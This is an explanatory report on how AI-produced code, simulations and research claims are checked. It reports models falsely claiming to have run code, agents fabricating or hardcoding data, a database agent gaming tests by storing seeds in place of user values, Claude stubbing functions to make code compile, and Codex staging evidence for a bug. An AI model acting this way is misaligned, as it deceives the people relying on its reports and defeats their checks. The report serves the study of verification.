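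Models can also be too lenient. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests research claims against recorded evidence, a fixed checker found all 553 planted faults. Language models with the same evidence found 61.8%, or 57.7% when they had a calculator. Code is clearly the better checker where someone can write down an exact rule.

### Whether to trust one particular answer

A simulator reused for many what-if questions may be right about some and wrong about others. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues studied a loan office where every applicant in the records took exactly one day to fill in a form. A simulator written by a language model reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly, but it ignored the time listed for each applicant and always used one day. When asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, its answer was a full day late. Comparing the simulator with the records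 could not have revealed this error, because the time never varied in them.

The researchers built Vouch, a software library that decides whether to trust a simulator's answer to a particular question:

1. A language model turns the question into a structured change: what changes, for whom, by how much and when. Fixed code confirms that the people, steps and values involved are possible.
2. The simulator must exactly reproduce the recorded period that the question is about.
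3. Vouch makes small changes of the same type and checks their consequences. If another applicant's form takes an hour longer, that applicant's results must change, but nothing earlier may change. If a worker is absent from 8:00 to 12:00, that worker must not start a task during those hours.
4. Vouch keeps a record of failures and declines later questions that depend on the same type of change.

Vouch accepts an answer only if at least one test of the changed input passes and none fails. It does not examine the answer, so it needs no reference answer.

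The main results come from 7,056 simulator-question pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the 62 simulators, which cover manufacturing, computer operations, loans and a pharmacy.

| Check | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share of pairs with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks built into the code-writing platforms | 6,075 | 277 | 90.0% |
| Reproducing the records | 5,798 | 207 | 85.1% |
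| Vouch | 5,645 | 5 | 80.1% |

The abstract reports that Vouch removed 97.6% of wrong answers while still trusting 80.1% of all answers. The 97.6% is the drop from 207 wrong answers to 5, and excludes errors that a comparison with the records had already caught. Both percentages combine all three platforms, although the abstract attributes the result to one. On the platform that produced most of the errors, Vouch released no wrong answers but answered only 70.5% of the questions. On the other two, it released as many wrong answers as the comparison with the records did, five on one and none on the other.

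Most of the wrong answers, 195 of 277, followed a change in the probability that a case takes one route through the process instead of another. One question about the loan office was when a certain case would end if these probabilities changed. Six simulators gave the recorded time, about 13 hours, but the correct answer was about 58 hours. The records list the random number that decided each case's route, so Vouch could calculate that another case would have to switch routes. None of the simulators changed that case, and Vouch declined their answers.

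The choice of tests was essential, since tests that changed inputs without regard to the question still let through 205 wrong answers. Vouch's targeted tests need only about 1.5 extra simulator runs per question, but someone has to write them for each type of change. The tests also relied on unusually complete records, because a real business wouldn't know the random number behind each decision. Claude models helped write the simulators that supplied the reference answers, so a shared error could have gone unnoticed, although separate checks make this less likely.

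Vouch couldn't help when the rules changed. After the researchers added one worker to a team, 47.1% of the simulators' answers were wrong. Every simulator failed to reproduce the new records, so Vouch accepted none of their answers, including the correct ones. A simpler check worked better here. It accepted a simulator's answer only if a language model reached the same answer by reading the rules. It accepted answers to 47.4% of the questions, and all of those answers were correct.

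## Whether models run the checks they report and act on the results

In most experiments so far, the researchers' software ran the check and recorded the result. But when someone uses a model for everyday work, often the only evidence that it tested an answer is its own report. The model may not have run the test, or may have run it and ignored the result.

### Invented code runs

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* reports that the model still told users it had run Python, in one conversation on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user pointed out that a number it claimed to have tested wasn't prime, it attributed the error to a copying mistake.

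The researchers first noticed false claims about running code in their own conversations with a model. They then had another language model play the user in many more conversations and used software to search the transcripts for these claims. OpenAI's reasoning models made them more often than its GPT models did. Because the simulated users were trying to draw out false claims, the counts are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

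Transluce offered several possible explanations. Training that rewards correct final answers does not reward a model for truthfully describing how it reached them. A model trained with a code tool may also keep describing its use when the tool is missing. o3 also loses its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so if a user asks how it got an answer, it has no record of the process and has to produce a plausible account. This last explanation fits the later excuses better than it fits the original false claim.

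Halstead and Westover studied o3-mini, whose written reasoning gives some evidence of whether a false claim is deliberate. They gave it a program and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. When such requests were difficult, the model often claimed to have done work it hadn't, and its reasoning often showed that the deception was intentional. They argue that this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its written policies before answering, but they also list other explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them.

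### What developers' own reports measure

The *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test similar to Transluce's. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the card, describes 500 prompts that ask for something the model has no tool to do, such as running code or querying a database. Another 500 refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled blanks. The test checks whether the model claims to have the tool or invents the missing content.

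How truthfully agents summarise their work matters more when they can run code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's June 2026 card showing that Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The card also describes Fable 5 behaving differently when it detects that it is being graded, so the rate in everyday use may differ.

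A general honesty score would not have predicted Sonnet 4.6's result. On MASK, which tests whether pressure makes a model assert something it believes to be false, Sonnet 4.6 was honest 89.1% of the time, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. The two tests put models in different situations, and a good score on one is little reassurance about the other.

Newer models aren't always more honest. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows standing instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

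Anthropic also examined 886 real sessions of internal work with Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports from these sessions that the model skipped checks requiring almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The effort of checking therefore can't explain why it skipped them. A search for false claims of testing would also miss any guess that was presented as a fact without mentioning a test.

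### Reproducing physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on longer work that calls for a lot of checking. The agents received 30 published physics papers from 11 subfields and had to write programs from scratch to reproduce the numerical results. Experts at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, and their results served as reference answers that the agents couldn't see.

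Each agent attempted every paper three times and could write and run code in an isolated environment. A grading agent then compared the work with the experts' code and data. Accurate data counted for 60% of the score, correct code for 30%, and understanding the method and delivering everything requested for 5% each. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Agent | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
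|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.5 | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode with Minimax 2.7 | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 |
| OpenCode with GLM-5 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 |

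A successful reproduction required more than 90% on all four measures, and no agent achieved that on any paper. The best agent delivered nearly everything requested, but its data scored only 21%. Checking only that all the files were there would have revealed little wrong. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

### Inventing a result and missing a wrong one

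In several tasks, agents fabricated their data. Typically, an agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. It then filled the output files with numbers from a simplified formula, a hand-fitted curve or constants written into the code, instead of looking for the cause of the failure. The instructions explicitly prohibited hardcoded results.

In one condensed-matter task, the code seemed to contain a complete simulation, but one of the main stages only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential curves from constants the agent had put in, without using the simulation. In several figures, the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

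Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from their original instructions over a long session, but they didn't test this. The task may also have contributed because it required files in a fixed format, and agents could meet that requirement with a made-up file but not with an honest report of failure.

Other agents ran their calculations but did not notice that the results were wrong. In a task about ultrafast laser pulses, the program left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform. This moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so almost no light remained in the time window the agent was supposed to report. In an electrodynamics task, the scripts finished without an error but produced no output.

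An empty result is suspicious even without a reference answer to compare it with, but the agents almost never traced an anomaly to its cause. They usually accepted the output, and sometimes replaced it with a fabricated one.

Some wrong results were harder to spot. In a nuclear-physics task, the agent used a simplified calculation that kept the forces on the particles fixed, when they should have changed with the particles' arrangement. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. A check of only the binding energies might have missed the error.

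Fabricated data and overlooked errors need different remedies. A reviewer can expose fabricated data by tracing the numbers to the code that produced them, even if some of the numbers happen to be right. Tracing wouldn't reveal the laser error, because those numbers came from the simulation. The agent needed to compare the result with something it already knew, such as where the pulse should be, or try the program on a case with an exact solution. Qiu and colleagues found hardly any checks like these in the agents' records.

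### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also run a check and report it truthfully without having completed the task. If training or a prompt rewards a model for passing a test, a program that works only under the test's conditions gets the same reward as one that works everywhere. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a loop that keeps whichever version scores best will also keep one that benefits from a flaw in the test.

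How often models cheat depends heavily on the setting. The Decoder reported that in April 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found o3 trying to game METR's tests in about 1–2% of cases. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) discusses a Harvard preprint that reports a rate of 94% for agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then ran Claude Code 200 times on a project that already contained an approved cheat, and it never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code that agents see.

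*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, November 2026) describes a widely repeated example in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed the tests but had stopped storing data. Lorica's source was a talk by Ion Stoica of UC Berkeley, whose group had published the primary account in May in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026).

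The database was a key-value store, which must return the last value a user saved under a given key. The agent's system tested each new version for correctness and speed. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed jumped roughly sixfold. The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to look up values.

The benchmark generated each test value from its key and a small seed, so the agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on request. The program always returned the right bytes, so it passed the correctness checks.

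Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a set of notes on another of Stoica's talks, simplifies this slightly by describing the program as calculating each value from the key alone. In the primary account, the program stored some data, though not the values.

An example specification in the May paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory budget of 8 GB. Storing the seeds instead would take only 4 GB. But real users' data doesn't come from a seed, so the program couldn't return it.

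In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two faults in the check. The first is a *requirement gap*, a difference between what people want and what they write down, because the written requirements omitted the rule that the store must keep the values users supply. The second is a *model gap*, a difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones, because the benchmark used predictable values. Less predictable test values would have exposed this program, but the requirement would still have been missing.

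Gaps in a specification are much easier to find when they make a program fail than when they make it faster. In another run, Liu and colleagues specified a memory budget of 8 GB but didn't ask for any to be left free. The agent's program used all 8 GB before it had done any work and ran out of memory within 30 seconds, so the omission was obvious. The database shortcut was discovered only because a person distrusted a good result.

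The researchers recommend adding hidden randomness to the test values and testing whether data survives a restart. Their system also has an auditing agent that periodically inspects the code for shortcuts and writes new tests. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that extra reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

Optimising against a check is safer when the requirement is easy to state in full. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents repeatedly rewrote to make it faster. Every version needed a formal proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the exact original. The proof covers every possible input, so a program that relied on predictable test data could not have passed. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared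 with 5.77 seconds for a program written in Rust. The proof doesn't cover other properties, such as security.

Tests may also miss part of a job even when nobody exploits them. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers reviewed 15 code changes made by an agent. They estimated that the changes that passed all the human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes' work, and at least 15 minutes each, before a project could accept them.

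### What an outside log settles

The software that executes an agent's commands can log each command and its output somewhere the agent can't edit, so people can verify a model's claim that it ran a check. If o3 claims to have run Python and the log contains no such run, the claim is false.

Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, praises a study by Xinya Du for grading Claude Code's work with outside software instead of relying on Claude's own reports. Du ran the study after users accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning work in November 2026. It tested, over 855 sessions, whether Claude Code works differently depending on what it is told about how its output will be used. In some sessions, for example, the prompt said that the code would become training data for a new model. Zafar also recommends recording "I couldn't check" as a separate outcome, so that nobody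 mistakes it for a pass.

But a log can't prove that the agent ran the right check. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer danluu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had confirmed this with a test. It then produced a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it.

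When danluu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, it turned out that Codex had staged the evidence by building an artificial browser environment that made the bug appear. A log of that session could still have contained a real test with a real failure. Codex's next suggestion was correct, and danluu still thought Codex had saved a lot of time.

The table shows what a log could establish in this case and the earlier ones.

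| Case | What the log would show | What someone would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| o3's Python run | No code ran | Whether the answer is right anyway |
| Electrodynamics scripts | They finished without an error | Why there is no output |
| Condensed-matter figures | Scripts ran and produced them | Whether the numbers came from the simulation |
| The faster database | It passed the correctness checks | Whether it keeps users' data |
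| The staged bug | The test failed after the change | Whether the test used the real program |

Even a log from a proof checker doesn't show whether the statement proved is the one intended. Lorica describes a comparison between an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion and its translation into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. At one point the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it proved a weaker result. Lean had checked the reasoning correctly, but someone had to compare the two statements to find the difference.

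Logs are more useful for checking whether an agent acted on a result, because they show what it did next. They can show that an agent submitted a program after a failed test, as models did when the tests were printed in the question, or answered before finishing its experiment, as in PhysMent. But a count of completed rounds can mislead. In one of Liu and colleagues' 50-round runs, the agent decided at round 22 that further changes were too risky, and kept producing rounds without trying to improve the program. The researchers discovered this by reading its reasoning. In a later run with a better prompt, the agent found a faster design.

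## Case reports from long projects

Most of the tests so far covered one program, one simulation or one agent session. In a project that lasts days or weeks, later work builds on results that have already passed a check, so a mistake the check missed can affect much of that work before anyone notices it. Detailed records of single projects show how this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

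### A graphene simulation in six stages

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher, with help from GPT and Claude, simulated one way of making graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Methane and hydrogen pass over copper foil in a hot furnace, where the methane breaks down and leaves carbon on the copper. The simulator was MOOSE, in which Song and colleagues found so many silent failures. The researcher had studied electrical engineering and could program a little, but had no training in fluid flow or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE.

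When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in one prompt, every file that either model wrote failed to converge. The researcher then built the simulation in six stages and set a numerical criterion before starting each one. A newcomer who can't judge whether a gas flow looks right can still compare a number with a hand calculation.

| Stage | What it adds | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
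| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube and 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane | The methane fraction stays uniform when nothing reacts |
| 3 | Gas flow | The speed in the centre is twice the inlet speed, to within 1% |
| 4 | The effect of heat on the flow | The gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Methane carried by the expanding gas | Mass balances to within 1%, and the methane fraction stays uniform when nothing reacts |
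| 6 | Reactions on the copper | Coverage stays between 0 and 1, methane balances to within 0.3%, and the result matches stage 5 when nothing reacts |

### A false summit

Chiang and He use the term *false summit* for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. Both models produced one when they had to describe how the gas carries methane.

As the gas heats up, its density ρ falls to about a quarter and its speed u rises about fourfold, so the mass flow ρu stays the same. If nothing reacts, the methane fraction Y should stay the same too. The correct equation contains the term ∇·(ρuY), which is the net flow of methane out of each small region. This term is zero when ρu and Y are constant.

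Both models instead chose a MOOSE component that calculates ∇·(uY), without the density. Because u rises as the gas heats, this term isn't zero even when Y is constant. The simulation treats the nonzero term as methane leaving the region and lowers Y. This false loss appears in the heated zone around the copper, where a real reaction would also use up methane.

This loss was less than 1%. The 73% loss in the paper's abstract comes from another faulty version, which effectively removed the flow term to get rid of the first error. Methane then fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the heated zone, which also looked like real chemistry.

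Switching off the reactions exposes both versions, because any loss that remains can't come from chemistry. With the correct equation, the difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01%. The researcher's criteria had included this test since stage 2, but the expanding flow that causes the error first appeared in stage 4. Chiang and He therefore recommend repeating the test at every stage that involves methane.

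### Three wrong versions and one explanation

Claude's first version of the surface reactions also looked finished when it wasn't. It left out the hydrogen reaction that removes carbon, and the factor of (1 − coverage) that slows carbon deposition as the copper fills up. The copper filled up, but the methane level didn't visibly change.

Claude attributed this to a low Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas moves. When the number is low, fresh gas arrives faster than the reaction uses it up, so the methane level barely changes. The explanation is sound physics, but the methane level would also stay unchanged if the reaction had no connection to the gas.

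The next version had that fault. Its reaction boundary had no effect, it used a fixed methane value, and some of its units were wrong. Claude gave the same explanation. A third version inverted the density formula and covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast. Claude defended this result too, in increasing detail over three prompts.

The third version kept coverage between 0 and 1, and its mass balance was accurate almost to the limit of the computer's precision. But none of the criteria concerned time. Dividing the amount of carbon that fits on the copper by the deposition rate gives a growth time of roughly 100 seconds, which would have exposed the error. (A rate given elsewhere in the paper implies about half an hour, so the error may have been larger still.)

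GPT also gave the Damköhler explanation when its simulation showed no reaction. The real cause was a bug that had reduced deposition almost to zero, and the researcher found it by simulating an artificially thick piece of copper. Changing the conditions so that the explanation predicts a visible effect is a much better test than asking the model whether its explanation is right.

### Silent drift

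A wrong number can also survive from one stage to the next, which Chiang and He call *silent drift*. In stage 3, GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second. The correct value follows from the flow rate. At the furnace's low pressure and 300 K, the gas takes up about 1,750 cm³ per second, and the tube's cross-section is 5.07 cm²:

1,750 / 5.07 ≈ 345 cm/s = 3.45 m/s

The same calculation at 1,273 K gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT probably used the furnace temperature instead of the inlet temperature.

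The error passed stage 3 because the criterion was a ratio. In a smooth, slow flow through this kind of channel, the gas at the centre should move twice as fast as the gas at the inlet, whatever the inlet speed. The wrong inlet speed remained through 13 more prompts, into the final stage. Comparing stage 6 with stage 5 couldn't reveal it, because both used the same speed.

### What the prompt counts show

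The researcher also repeated the project with instructions drawn from published work. The table shows how many prompts each version needed.

| | GPT | GPT with literature | Claude | Claude with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

In the final stage, providing literature reduced the number of prompts by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude. One of the four instructions stated the correct transport term, so much of this reduction came from ruling out a known error. The literature summary mentioned that hydrogen removes carbon, but Claude left this out until the researcher made it an explicit requirement.

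Claude's three wrong versions of the surface reactions all came from the run with literature, so fewer prompts didn't mean fewer hidden errors. Claude's total number of conversation turns also rose, from 35 to between 40 and 45. The same person did every run, so practice may explain part of the reduction in prompts. GPT also changed from version 5.4 to 5.5 during the run without literature.

The study shows that these failures can happen and explains how they escaped notice, but it can't establish how common they are or whether GPT and Claude generally make different kinds of mistakes. It also doesn't show that the finished model predicts real graphene growth. In one version, the deposition constant was about 53 times too small to produce visible growth, and the correction raised it to a plausible value without using any measurements.

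### Searching against a scorer

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, checks candidates automatically, so it can try far more of them than the graphene project, where a person applied the criteria. The user supplies a program that scores mathematical objects, and a language model writes programs that search for high-scoring ones. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and the model then modifies the programs that scored well. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of objects.

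Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

One problem asks for the largest constant for which a certain inequality holds for every non-negative function. Any such function sets an upper limit on the constant, so the scorer only has to calculate that limit. A simple function gives about 1.571, and the previous best limit was 1.50992. AlphaEvolve found a lower limit with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

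The search also found loopholes in the scorers. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the scorer tests it at only 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero between those points could outscore every function that obeys the rule. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such approximations, as well as unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the set-up. A flaw that would rarely affect a single answer matters much more in a search, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another project with AlphaEvolve, discusses apparently perfect scores that came from a weak test suite or a faulty scorer.

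More careful arithmetic can close some of these loopholes. *Interval arithmetic* calculates a range that is certain to contain the true value, so it can rule out a dip anywhere between two points. Exact arithmetic uses fractions to avoid rounding. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better bound on how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. The search used ordinary rounded numbers. A separate program then converted the final solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly, and rounded each logarithm in the direction that could not make the result look better than it was. This keeps the search fast and keeps its rounding errors out of the final bound, though they can still waste time.

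Exact scoring still covers only the cases the program runs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that people must still prove that a pattern in those cases holds in general.

Georgiev and colleagues faced this problem with *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. They looked for small ones in a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with this many points:

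p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

Deep Think, another Google system, derived and proved formulas like this one. The researchers compared the formulas with the sizes of the actual sets for several primes. For p = 5, for example, the formula and a count of the points in the construction both give 53. Such matches made the proofs more credible. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, produced a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean could confirm.

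In four dimensions there was only an approximate formula, so the researchers had no exact number to compare with their counts. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they had to check it by hand.

### Multiplying two factors

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check exactly. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public challenge to find its two prime factors. Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored it with Claude on September 19, 2026. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 graphics processors running continuously for that time. Claude helped adapt existing factoring software to run on them.

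*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. They end in 919 and 489, whose product, 449,391, ends in the same three digits as RSA-896. A computer can check all 270 digits almost instantly.

This check has no tolerance and no translation step, since the question asks for two numbers with a given product. It works regardless of how someone found the factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the RSA-896 factorization was the second factoring record in 16 days. Eric Lu, who set the earlier one, said he had used "good old paper and pencil", and reports conflicted about whether AI was involved. Even so, one division was enough to confirm the factor, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* But multiplication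 can't establish how much of the RSA-896 work Claude did or how much computing it took.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Large programs rarely have a check that covers everything they should do, but a rewrite can be compared with the old program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

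Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On one system, the suite had about 60,000 tests with 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed the suite on every platform, with no tests deleted or skipped. Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

Checking only that the code compiled would not have been enough. When told to make it compile, Claude at first replaced the functions that didn't compile with stubs, another case of passing a check without doing the task. The full tests also produced a false reject. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory for nesting and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

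After the merge, Sumner's team found and fixed 19 *regressions*, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. The table shows four of them.

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust removes a certain kind of assertion from release builds, along with any code inside it, but Zig had always run that code | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
| Rust stops the program if text stored in two-byte units has an odd number of bytes, but the Zig version ignored the last byte | Reading such text crashed Bun |
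| The port contained a placeholder of 64 where the original value was 2,048 | The limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded |
| Zig processed colour codes before inserting a name, but the Rust version did so afterwards | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

These faults appeared only with a particular kind of build, an unusual input or a very large project, so even a million comparisons could miss them. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which probably made them hard for the reviewing copies of Claude to spot too.

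The old program wasn't a perfect reference either. The new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. The port had also copied an old mistake that could make Bun write just past the end of a list, but Rust's built-in bounds check made the program crash visibly instead.

Testing continued after the merge. The team ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on automatically generated input, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. The team also added 1,517 tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun is designed to replace. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen criticises the repeatedly missed release dates and a backlog of more than 5,000 proposed changes. The release also contained many new features, so the delay doesn't measure how long it took to make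 the port reliable. Sumner's count of 19 regressions dates from July, and users of the stable version may have found more.

### Comparing the checks

| Case | Who wrote the check | Did it exist beforehand? | Was it exact? | What passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene | The researchers | No, they set criteria for each stage | Mostly not, with tolerances of up to 1% | A wrong inlet speed |
| AlphaEvolve | The mathematicians using it | No, they wrote a scorer for each problem | Only in some cases | Objects that exploited approximations |
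| RSA-896 | Nobody had to, since the challenge number is the check | Yes | Yes | Nothing wrong |
| Bun | Mostly Bun's developers, before the port | Yes | Usually, but only for the inputs tested | At least 19 regressions |

A precise check can still miss a large error. In Claude's third graphene model, mass balanced almost perfectly, but the graphene covered the copper 200 times too fast. The RSA check is strong because it is exact and covers the whole question. Bun's tests covered far more behaviour than the graphene criteria, but still only a sample of what people do with the program.

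Neither the model nor the user can shape an existing check to fit a new answer. In the graphene study, the researchers finalized the best tests for the two false summits only after they knew what had gone wrong. Those tests would be useful in the next project, but their success in this one doesn't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar error.

People announce a factored number or a finished port, but most failed attempts go unreported, so we can't use RSA-896 and Bun to estimate how often such projects succeed. Georgiev and colleagues reported every problem they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result, so their results are a better guide to what the method can do.
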